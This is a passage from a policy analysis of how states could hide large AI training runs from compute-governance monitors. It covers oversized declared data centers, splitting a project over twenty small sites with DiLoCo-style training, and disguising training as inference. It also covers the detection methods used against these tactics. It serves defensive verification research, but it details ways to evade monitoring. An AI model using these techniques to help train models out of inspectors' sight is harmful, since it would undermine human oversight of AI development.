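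If other chips behave like the A100, a site would need about 244,000 declared H100-equivalents to hide the reference project's capacity at the 0.41 level, and 1.7 million at the 0.059 level. The largest site in Epoch AI's database has about 1.1 million. Energy metering could therefore prevent a single site from hiding the whole project, but only if the state also let monitors re-run its work.

### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

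Monitors can estimate a site's IT power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, even if the operator won't let them in. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit and measures its size and the number and diameter of its fans. It then estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products and calculates:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

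The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting.

The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, such as estimates based on the number of chips. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using those same figures, so errors at new sites could be larger. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and says its estimates of cooling capacity could in principle be off by a factor of two.

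Even an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 is too imprecise to detect oversizing. The range for the example site would be 286 to 560 megawatts, and adding the reference project would bring the site's true power to 550 megawatts, still within that range. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Across four such buildings, the highest and lowest estimates differ by about 200 megawatts, roughly what the reference project would draw.

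Some buildings' power capacity is especially hard to estimate from the cooling equipment visible outside. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Inspectors at a declared site can read the cooling capacity from the equipment's nameplates, so images are more useful for spotting changes between visits. If the reference project used air-cooled units, it would need 80 to 165 more of them, which an analyst would easily notice even without a good estimate of their capacity. But if the operator had installed enough cooling for future growth at the start, there would be no new units for images to show.

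### Counting the chips

Inspectors can also count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the declaration. If the example site used H100 servers, it would have about 33,000, and the reference project would add 12,500, or 27 percent of the new total. If the operator mixed these in with the others, inspectors who checked ten servers at random would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one undeclared server.

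An operator would therefore do better to keep undeclared chips in a separate room, or to move them out before a visit. Random checks work only if inspectors can choose from every room in the building, so they first need verified building plans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes security cameras at the doors, mainly to stop declared chips from leaving. The cameras would also record undeclared chips arriving.

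### Telling training from permitted work

None of these counts would reveal a site that used its declared chips for a forbidden training run. Many agreements would still permit inference (running a finished model to answer requests), which uses the same chips and mostly the same arithmetic as training.

Training and inference often use different shares of the chips' rated speed, but an operator can disguise this. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40 percent and inference 20 percent. Slowing training to 20 percent would make it look more like inference, but it would take twice as long. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^27 operations would take 19 months instead of nine and a half, which gives monitors much more time to notice. A run of 10^24 operations would take 14 hours instead of seven, a delay that would hardly matter to a state.

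*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested more detailed measurements, using the power, temperature and activity readings that Nvidia chips already provide. Over five rounds, the researchers alternately invented ways to disguise training and improved the detector. The detector was 98.2 percent accurate overall, but only 43 to 87 percent accurate on the hardest disguised workloads. The method also works only if the operator can't falsify the readings, and a state that owns the chips could try to.

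A sensor clamped around the chip's power cables avoids that problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which the disguise that was hardest to detect mixed inference with a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model. This lowered the detection rate to between 48 and 88 percent, but a second test, which looked for the brief drop in current each time training updated the model, raised it to at least 98 percent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that the disguises reduced the chip's output by 28 to 69 percent.

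Another approach is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors briefly read the operator's code while recording the power use of approved work. Afterwards, they would need only the power readings. An operator hiding training would then have to make its power use resemble that of one particular workload, which is harder than just making it not look like training.

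Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a training detector on one Nvidia H200. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

The detector's weak point is the recording of approved work from which it sets its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a recording of about 28 minutes, the detector missed one kind of disguised training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to be certain what the chips were running during the recording.

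The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. On 100,000 chips, that rate would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Monitors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, which a large training run would cause. Kimpson's test used a single chip and a very small model, so it gives little evidence of how well this would work at a large site.

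Monitors may have only a power meter for the whole facility. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. The paper's detector found at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

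The best disguise varied the amount of work between pauses and hid 73 percent of the five-minute samples from the detector. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. That is about the same penalty as in Scher and Thiergart's example, so a state that would accept either penalty would probably accept the other.

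The simulation leaves out some problems that a real monitor would face. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the regular rhythm that training produces in the power draw, and an operator might install them anyway to protect the grid. The monitor would then need a meter on the batteries or on the chips' side of them. Some inference also has a regular rhythm. If the agreement allows small training runs, detecting the rhythm of training would not show that a run is over the limit.

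The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that models increasingly gain ability from extra computing during inference, and that the two may come to look more alike on the chip.

### Limiting what the chips can do together

Monitors could instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into groups of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inference would still work because each group only needs to exchange text with the outside. By their estimate, a group running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model would receive about 85 kilobytes a second. Training the same model across many groups would require each group to send and receive 812 gigabytes at every step, and a step took about six seconds.

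Sending that much data once over a link of one megabit a second would take 75 days. Compressing it to one bit per model parameter would reduce this to about five days, which is still far too slow. Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken the limit, and operators would need a faster link whenever they loaded a new model. Inspectors would also have to check for hidden cables and radios. But they could do this without seeing the operator's code, and the limit would work with existing chips.

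For permitted training, Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register of what their chips did, and that monitors re-run samples of it in a data center that both sides trust. The monitors would then add up the verified work and check whether enough chip time was left for a violation. This is difficult because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10^25 operations might use 1.5 × 10^25. An operator that claimed the extra work without doing it would have 5 × 10^24 operations to spare, five times a cap of 10^24.

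### Cheating where inspectors already visit

A state that oversizes a declared data center has to break the agreement in a building that inspectors know about, and hide the violation through every visit, meter reading and staff interview. A secret site avoids these checks until someone finds it. This fits Baker's nuclear cases, where the major failures were mostly at undeclared sites.

If weekly checks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of finding a forbidden training run, the chance of finding it within nine and a half months would be about 99 percent. But a disguise that works once may keep working. In the simulation of facility meters, 25 of 200 runs with the best disguise would probably have escaped detection however long the monitor watched. Adding different kinds of checks is therefore more useful than repeating the same one more often.

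The state could also refuse access when inspectors came close to detecting undeclared use. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation. This would give other states grounds to act without proof of what the chips were doing.

The one advantage of oversizing for the state is that spare capacity is legal until someone misuses it. A government could build large reserves in good faith and decide years later to use them, or expel the inspectors and start training the same day. The reference project's chips could exceed the lowest cap within hours, long before other states could respond.

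An agreement could reduce this risk by letting operators reserve land and grid capacity but barring them from installing switchgear or cooling in a hall until they have declared the chips for it. A state without a stockpile would then have to order that equipment before it could use the hall, and at 2025 lead times the switchgear alone would take about 44 weeks. Honest operators would face the same wait each time they expanded, so many would probably object.

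## Spreading capacity over many small sites

A state that wants to keep its chips away from inspectors can also make each hidden site smaller. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each replace one with 100,000. They estimate that each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly the power used by 5,500 American homes. Dividing the reference project's 150 megawatts by 20 gives 7.5 megawatts per site, including power for the network between the servers. With cooling and electrical losses, each site would draw 9 to 10.5 megawatts.

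### What twenty sites would have to buy

| Item | One large site | Twenty small sites, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Substation transformers | 2 to 4 | Usually none |
| High-voltage breakers | 4 to 6 | Usually none |
| Pad-mounted transformers | 80 to 110 | 80 to 120 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 40 to 55 sets | 40 to 60 sets |
| Cooling plant | 6 large towers, or 80 to 165 chillers or dry coolers | 100 to 180 chillers or dry coolers |
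| Uninterruptible power supplies | Up to 100 | Up to 100 |
| Backup generators | Up to 70 | Up to 80 |

Splitting the project doesn't reduce the amount of equipment. Each small site would need four pad-mounted transformers to supply its computing equipment, for a total of 80, compared with 79 at one large site. Some totals rise slightly because each site needs a whole number of units. But splitting lets the state buy common equipment instead of rare equipment. An order for four pad-mounted transformers and a few air-cooled chillers could come from a hospital or a small factory.

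In the earlier false-alarm example, a monitor had to investigate about 50 unexplained orders for substation transformers a year and had an 80 percent chance of catching the order for a hidden site. For pad-mounted transformers, about 5,000 innocent orders a year were unexplained. If the hidden project places one order for each of its 20 sites, and the monitor investigates 50 of the unexplained orders at random, the chance of catching at least one hidden order is only about 15 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 480 investigations a year. These figures assume that every investigation of a hidden order succeeds, which is optimistic for such small sites.

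The state would also avoid the longest wait, which is for substation transformers. In the earlier example of 78 weeks of talks, these arrived almost a year after the agreement took effect, while pad-mounted transformers arrived well before it. A state with 20 small sites could therefore have all its essential electrical equipment in storage before anyone had to report an order.

### What a local grid can supply

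A site can do without its own substation only if the utility can supply it at distribution voltage, usually 10 to 35 kilovolts. Utilities do this through feeders, which are lines from a local substation to nearby customers. The power a feeder can carry, in megawatts, is:

1.73 × *V* × *I* × 0.95 / 1,000

Here *V* is the voltage in kilovolts, *I* is the current in amperes, and 0.95 is the power factor. Main feeders are commonly built for 400 to 600 amperes.

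| Feeder voltage | At 400 amperes | At 600 amperes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilovolts | 6.6 megawatts | 9.9 megawatts |
| 12.47 kilovolts | 8.2 megawatts | 12.3 megawatts |
| 34.5 kilovolts | 22.7 megawatts | 34 megawatts |

A small site drawing 9 to 10.5 megawatts would take up most or all of a feeder on a 12.47-kilovolt system, which is common in the United States, so the utility would probably have to run a separate line to it. On a 10-kilovolt system, the site might need two lines. At 34.5 kilovolts it could share a feeder with other customers. Utilities set their own rules on which customers must connect at a higher voltage, so some of the 20 sites might still need a small substation.

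Utilities already supply many light factories this way. Each of these sites would draw only slightly more than the 8 megawatts first available at xAI's Memphis site.

The power would still have to pass through substation transformers. The state would be using spare capacity that utilities had already installed, but 10 megawatts is a large load for a local substation. If there isn't enough spare capacity, the utility has to add or replace a transformer. The new unit would often be rated at only 20 to 40 MVA, below the 50 MVA reporting threshold suggested earlier, and the utility would have a legitimate reason to order it. Monitors would learn more by asking the utility which customer needed the upgrade than by tracking the transformer order.

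### How separate sites can train one model

A single site could exceed the strictest training caps on its own, so cooperation between sites matters mainly under the higher caps. At 40 percent of rated speed, a site with 5,000 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in about six days, 10^25 in about two months and 10^27 in almost 16 years.

In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, which takes a few seconds, they average their proposed changes to the model. This requires very fast connections. Low-communication training lets each group work alone for longer. The best-known family of methods is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

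1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy separately for a fixed number of steps, *H*.
3. The site subtracts its new parameters (the numbers that make up the model) from the old ones. The difference records what its training has changed.
4. A coordinating computer collects these differences and averages them.
5. The coordinator uses the average to update the shared model. It also carries over part of the previous updates, which works better than simply averaging the sites' models.
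6. Every site receives the updated model and starts again.

With *M* sites, the average in the fourth step is:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ_old − θ_*m*)

Here θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round and θ_*m* is the model at site *m* after its *H* steps. Because the sites communicate once every *H* steps instead of after every step, total traffic falls by a factor of *H*.

Later versions reduce the demands on the network further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so there is no sudden peak in traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for sites to wait for each other. Its coordinator combines the updates that have arrived, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and lets a failed site catch up later.

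Other methods compress the updates. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) made each update 146 times smaller by sending only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits each. Each site saved what it left out and added it to later updates. The sites also communicated only once every 30 steps, so total traffic was more than 4,000 times lower than if they had sent uncompressed updates at every step.

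Even this would not get around the strict network limit that Scher and Thiergart propose for declared data centers. With updates compressed by a factor of 146, each exchange in their example would still take about 12 hours, while 30 steps of training take three minutes. But the limit works only where inspectors can check the cables, so it does not constrain hidden sites.

### What the largest runs have achieved

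| Run | Model size | Separate groups of chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion parameters | Up to 14 | Computing 82.1 percent of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion parameters | Up to 20 | Computing 94.5 percent of the time |
| Google, comparison with ordinary training (2026) | Up to 9 billion parameters | 8 | Similar test scores |
| Google, across four US regions (2026) | 12 billion parameters | Four regions | More than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization |

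Covenant-72B was the largest training run over the internet when Lidin and colleagues published it in March 2026. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a much smaller model, each exchange took 8.3 minutes after about 38 minutes of computing.

Covenant-72B used as many sites as the divided reference project, but most had only eight Nvidia B200 chips. Twenty such sites have about as much computing capacity as 370 H100s, and the reference project has roughly 270 times that. The whole training run used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or about half of the lowest proposed cap.

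The share of time spent computing also doesn't account for the learning that can be lost when models train separately, diverge and are then averaged. Covenant-72B scored about as well as two models of similar size that other groups had trained in ordinary data centers, but Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models used different data and training methods.

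Google's experiments are better evidence on this point. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with both the new method and ordinary training, and found similar performance at every size. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) summarizes results in which the new method scored 64.1 percent on average and ordinary training scored 64.4 percent. The run across four regions needed links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. However, Google's most striking figures on hardware failures come from simulations. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, the simulated system did useful work 88 percent of the time.

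The earlier *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) even found that DiLoCo could outperform ordinary training, as measured by the model's prediction error, while cutting communication more than 100-fold. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most research has used such measures, and few researchers have tested how the models perform after further training for particular tasks. The newer work partly fills this gap. Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that their method does not harm later training, and Covenant-72B's chat version gave mixed but broadly competitive results.

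Nobody has published a test with 20 sites of 5,000 chips, so the loss at that scale has to be estimated with a model. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) multiplies separate estimates for infrequent communication, compression and drift between copies. Drift usually causes the largest loss, which grows with the number of sites. Rahman estimates that efficiency falls from about 80 percent with two sites to 60 percent with seven and 37 percent with 34. Interpolating between the last two figures gives about 45 percent for 20 sites.

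That is probably too pessimistic for the reference project. Rahman modeled very small sites with slow internet connections. Sites with 5,000 chips could hold larger models, which Rahman assumed suffer less from drift. The estimates also extrapolate a long way from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, so the true loss could be quite different.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could easily afford to split its training over 20 sites even if that cost 30 percent more. The 30 percent figure is illustrative. An increase of that size would add $1.7 billion to the reference project's whole cost of $5.7 billion.

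The delay from using many sites might matter more than the added cost. A training run of 10^27 operations takes nine and a half months at one site. To produce an equally good model, 20 sites would need about 12 months with a 30 percent penalty and 21 months at 45 percent efficiency. Even 21 months might be acceptable. Rahman argues that developers currently avoid very long runs because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake them. If an agreement slowed that progress, the longest worthwhile run would rise from about four and a half months to two years.

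### The chance of finding at least one site

Dividing the project gives monitors more places to find. If they have a probability *p* of finding each site before the training ends, and the searches are independent, the probability that they find at least one of *n* sites is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance of finding each site | 10 sites | 20 sites | 50 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
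| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | Over 99% |

Random inspections could have a good chance of finding at least one of 20 hidden sites, even if the chance of finding any particular one is low. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings with grid connections of about the right size, including the 20 hidden sites. Inspectors who visited 100 of these buildings at random would have a 5 percent chance of visiting any particular hidden site, but a 64 percent chance of visiting at least one. They would need about 280 visits to raise the chance of visiting at least one to 95 percent.

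That is a lot by the standards of arms control. Rahman cites a rate of 18 a year for US and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities. At that rate, inspectors would have only a 17 percent chance of visiting one of the 20 sites in a year. They would do better to choose buildings using other clues, such as unexplained equipment orders.

The state's advantage depends on how much harder each small site is to find. If monitors would have a 90 percent chance of finding a single large site, splitting it into 20 helps the state only if their chance of finding each small site is below about 11 percent. The next table shows three ways this chance might fall as sites shrink from 150 megawatts to 7.5.

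| How the chance falls with size | Chance of finding each small site | Chance of finding at least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root of size | 20% | 99% |
| In proportion to size | 4.5% | 60% |
| With the square of size | 0.2% | 4% |

If a site's chance of being found is proportional to its size, the state gains little from splitting the project further. Even with an unlimited number of sites, monitors would have about a 59 percent chance of finding at least one. The state gains much more if a site's chance of being found falls faster than its size.

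Making a site smaller probably weakens some clues more than others. Satellite detection becomes much less likely, because Koopmanschap and Barten judge it reliable only above about 10 megawatts, and these sites are roughly that size. The chance that a worker reveals the site falls more slowly than its size, because even a small site needs guards and technicians. The clue from a grid connection application hardly depends on size, as long as the site is large enough for the utility to require a formal study.

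### When the sites have something in common

The formula assumes that the chance of finding one site is independent of whether another is found. In practice, the same government would run all 20 sites, probably with some of the same suppliers, contractors, staff and network operators. This can help or hurt the monitors.

A shared supplier or contractor can help monitors by exposing the project. If monitors have a 20 percent chance of learning about the project that way, in addition to a 5 percent chance of finding each site directly, their chance of finding something rises from 64 to 71 percent.

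Shared connections between sites matter more once monitors have found one site. Without such connections, finding one site leaves 95 percent of the hidden capacity in place, and a method like Google's would let the remaining sites continue training. But monitors would find nine or ten more sites on average if the records at the first gave them a 50 percent chance of finding each of the others. Rahman argues that inspecting one site can expose the rest, and recommends coordinated inspections so that the other sites don't keep operating.

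Monitors need time to coordinate inspections, and the training cap determines how much they have. With a cap of 10^27 operations, they could spend a few weeks tracing suppliers before confronting the state. If the cap were 10^24, each site could exceed it by itself in six days, so monitors would have to act as soon as they found the first site.

Similarity between the sites can also work against monitors. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the state has found a disguise that works everywhere, so monitors will find nothing. Otherwise, they have a 10 percent chance of finding each site. The average chance of finding any given site is still 5 percent, but the chance of finding at least one of 20 falls from 64 to 44 percent.

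Rahman warns that it may be hard to prove that a small site is part of a larger training run. That difficulty matters less if the agreement requires states to declare all clusters above a low threshold, because 5,000 undeclared chips would then be a violation whatever they were computing.

### More people, contracts and connections

Small sites need more staff for the same computing capacity. Keeping two people on duty day and night takes about ten employees, so 20 sites would need about 200. By comparison, TeraWulf plans to run the Hawesville site, which would have more than twice the reference project's power, with 95 employees plus Anthropic's own staff. If each employee had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 38 percent with 95 employees and 63 percent with 200.

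Those numbers are only illustrative, and workers at a small site might not know that anything about it was illegal. Rewards for reporting could help. Rahman points to a US securities program that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and to a bill passed by the US Senate that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. But Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective only against private developers, and gives them a low rating against states because a program run by one country can't easily reach or protect insiders in another.

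Each site also needs a building, a grid connection and probably local permits. If the utility studies every request for 5 megawatts or more, as in Memphis, all 20 sites would leave a record. In a country with many private utilities, the state would have to give each of them a believable explanation. In China, the government could deal mainly with State Grid, which it owns.

The sites also need network links, but even a fast link is weak evidence of evasion, because companies increasingly spread lawful AI training over several locations. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks for this purpose. Google had already trained one of its Gemini models in several data centers.

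Researchers disagree about how useful monitoring internet traffic would be. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, but concedes that a competent evader might defeat this. Rahman rates such monitoring as very low in effectiveness against both companies and states, because most traffic is encrypted and its volume can be ordinary. Rahman's case seems stronger, at least for broad monitoring. If monitors already suspect a site, its contracts with network companies could still help them find other sites.

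A state might avoid most of the construction by putting chips in existing data centers. Scher and Thiergart note that many of these have enough power for a 5,000-chip cluster. A building with spare power might need no new transformers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) describes a similar problem with rented chips, called "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. Procurement monitoring would not detect this, because the developer buys no equipment. To detect it, the cloud companies would have to share information about their customers.

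The term "structuring" comes from banking, where it means splitting a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a reporting requirement. Rahman argues that investigators who can uncover this could also uncover large hidden purchases of computing equipment. This is plausible for a private company buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. It is less convincing for transformers, because the reference project's 80 pad-mounted units cost far less and could go to 20 customers with no obvious connection. A reporting rule could apply to an owner's total purchases over, say, two years rather than to each order. That would catch a company that split its own orders, but not a state that used unrelated buyers.

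### Lower declaration thresholds

Lowering the size at which owners must declare a cluster is the most direct response to smaller sites. The table shows how many sites the reference project would have to be split into to keep each one below a given threshold. The thresholds of 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents come from proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, converted from operations per second. The highest threshold comes from a US rule proposed under a 2023 executive order that is no longer in force.

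| Threshold, in H100-equivalents | Minimum number of sites | IT power of each site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 or 2 | 75 to 150 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.5 megawatts |
| 100 | 1,000 | 150 kilowatts |
| 16 | 6,250 | 24 kilowatts |

A 5,000-chip site would escape only the highest of these thresholds. Under the others, the state would already be breaking the agreement by not declaring it. Lowering the threshold would not make the site easier to find, but its main benefit is that a state could no longer keep such sites legally or claim that it had forgotten to report them. The state would have to risk hiding them or divide its chips among far more sites. If monitors had a 0.1 percent chance of finding each site, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sites, and a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one of 6,250.

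Lower thresholds have a drawback for procurement monitoring in particular. A site with 1,000 chips needs about one large pad-mounted transformer. A site with 100 chips draws 150 kilowatts, which many commercial buildings can already supply, so it might need no new electrical equipment. Pushing evaders toward smaller sites would make them use more people and train less efficiently, but it would also remove the purchases that monitors watch.

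The burden on honest owners depends on what the threshold measures. Scher and Thiergart discuss a rule that would cover all data centers above about 5 megawatts, including all 20 hidden sites but also hundreds or thousands of others. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data-center power went to uses other than AI, so most of these owners would have no AI chips to declare. Some run classified government networks and would probably refuse inspections.

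Lowering the monitoring threshold would greatly increase the number of inspections needed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 megawatts. If a team of inspectors could visit 100 sites a year, it would take 300 teams to visit 30,000 sites annually. *The Closing Window* also concludes that lower limits would make monitoring harder and more intrusive.

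A chip threshold of 16 H100-equivalents affects fewer people, because research workstations with four to eight chips and single standard servers with eight fall below it. Rahman proposes adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed and can train larger models than their speed suggests. In Rahman's model, this would raise the cost of an illegal run of 10^25 operations by about 50 percent, with little effect on ordinary users. But the threshold still relies on owners to declare their chips, or on monitors to track them.

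Monitors could collect information about smaller sites without making every owner file a declaration. Utilities could report new connections above 5 megawatts, along with the customer's stated business, since many utilities already study requests of that size. The monitor would contact most owners only if their power use didn't match their stated business, such as a warehouse that used 10 megawatts day and night. The 5-megawatt threshold would cover each of the 20 sites in the example. To stay below it, a state would need at least 36 sites, or up to 42 with less efficient cooling.

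## Evidence that remains when purchases are hidden

A state that splits up its orders, or places them before an agreement begins, may leave monitors with no purchase worth investigating. But it still has to house the chips, power them, cool them and employ people who know about them. Monitors can look for each of these directly.

| Evidence | What it measures | Where it weakens | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
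| Satellite photographs | Buildings, cooling plant, substations and construction work | Below about 10 megawatts, or when the owner disguises the site | None |
| Thermal images | Heat from roofs and equipment | No tested threshold | None for satellites, airspace for drones and aircraft |
| Grid data | Electricity use over time | At 10 megawatts the site is one of many similar customers, at 0.1 megawatts one of millions | Utility records |
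| Chip records | Chips made, sold and installed | When few chips are missing, whatever the size of each site | Records from manufacturers and owners, and inspections |
| Insiders | What staff and contractors know | Gradually, as fewer people take part | State cooperation for interviews, none for espionage |

### Satellite photographs

Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings when seen from above. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing about 10 megawatts, fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a building that small is unusual.

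They conclude that satellites can find most undisguised sites above about 10 megawatts, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single open analysis, Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier from 2025, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

Only four sites in the sample were smaller than 10 megawatts, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, which is about the size a state would choose if it split the reference project into 20 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how many larger sites were in the sample. If there were ten, a perfect score would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 50, the lower limit would be 94 percent.

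A detection rate also leaves out false alarms. If a country had 100,000 large industrial and commercial buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have 1,000 false alarms to check.

FAS is more pessimistic about finding unknown sites. It considers satellite photographs best suited to data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts whose location is already known, and describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. The two assessments partly concern different tasks, since recognizing a data center in a given image is easier than searching a whole country for one. For a search, it is probably safer to rely on the FAS assessment.

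Analysts usually narrow the search with public records. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that the United States has no downloadable public list of planned data centers and that developers often work through obscure holding companies. Cleanview still found more than 500 projects. But according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI accepts that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity. These are ordinary commercial projects, whereas a government building a secret site could also keep it out of the permit files.

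Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The reference project is at the top of that range, where they think concealment would be difficult but not impossible. They describe this conclusion as very uncertain, partly because intelligence agencies may have methods that open research doesn't cover.

Photographs are most useful while a site is under construction. FAS followed the construction of Khazna's 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows fenced construction yards five months before Khazna announced the project. In April 2025, the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. FAS puts the usual time from concept to operation at 18 to 30 months, so monitors would have many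 chances to photograph a new site, but far fewer to photograph the conversion of a factory, because much of that work is indoors.

### Thermal images

A photograph can show that a site has cooling equipment, but not whether the equipment is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey that found cooling units installed across the roof of a 50-megawatt data center in Vineland, all of them cold. The site had a reported start date of October 2025 but was not yet operating. Monitors could use the same method to check whether a supposedly closed factory is still giving off heat.

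Satellites can now do some thermal monitoring without entering anyone's airspace. SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that shows the cooling systems and substations. Its pixels are 3.5 meters across, so a building of 2,000 square meters would fill about 160 of them. The same building would fill only a fifth of one pixel in the thermal band of the older Landsat 8 satellite, where pixels are 100 meters across.

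SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises the ability to detect from thermal images when a data center starts operating. SatVu sells these images, and its Texas and Vineland examples are both known sites, so they don't show how often the images would reveal an unknown one. A hot roof also isn't enough to identify a data center, because bakeries, foundries and cold stores give off heat too. Cooling towers release much of their heat by evaporating water, which makes the equipment look cooler than its load would suggest. One possible clue is that a data center's temperature may stay within a narrow range all day, because the chips run constantly.

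### Underwater and underground sites

Satellites can't see a data center on the seabed, and its heat is hard to detect. Teague and colleagues calculated how much a cluster of 150 to 200 megawatts would warm the water. They assumed 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. The temperature rise in degrees Celsius is about:

*P* / (*C* × *v* × *w* × *d*)

Here *P* is the heat in watts, *C* is the heat capacity of a cubic meter of seawater (about 4 million joules per degree), *v* is the speed of the current in meters per second, *w* is the width of the cluster in meters, and *d* is the depth in meters to which the heat mixes. If a 200-megawatt cluster is 100 meters wide and its heat mixes to a depth of 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second would keep the rise to 0.3 degrees. The sea surface naturally varies by about that much, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a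 calm lake, a 150-megawatt cluster could warm the water by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, which would be much easier to notice.

Sound travels further but is hard to attribute. The cluster's transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could detect the hum from roughly 5 to 20 kilometers away. Monitors would usually have to place the microphone inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone, so monitors would probably need a sonar survey to confirm what they had heard. An agreement would have to permit such surveys explicitly.

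Construction is much easier to detect than operation. The few ships that can lay large power cables normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot those that stop broadcasting. But Teague and colleagues point out that a cable laid before monitoring began, or during what looked like ordinary commercial work, would leave no distinguishing trace. Repairs might still expose the site, because large training clusters need frequent hands-on maintenance and each visit would bring ships to the same spot. Starting monitoring early matters on land for similar reasons, although archived photographs would at least show when a building went up.

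For underground sites, monitors could use ground sensors that detect vibrations from fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the sensors as a way to confirm suspected sites rather than to search for unknown ones, because someone has to install them nearby.

### Grid data

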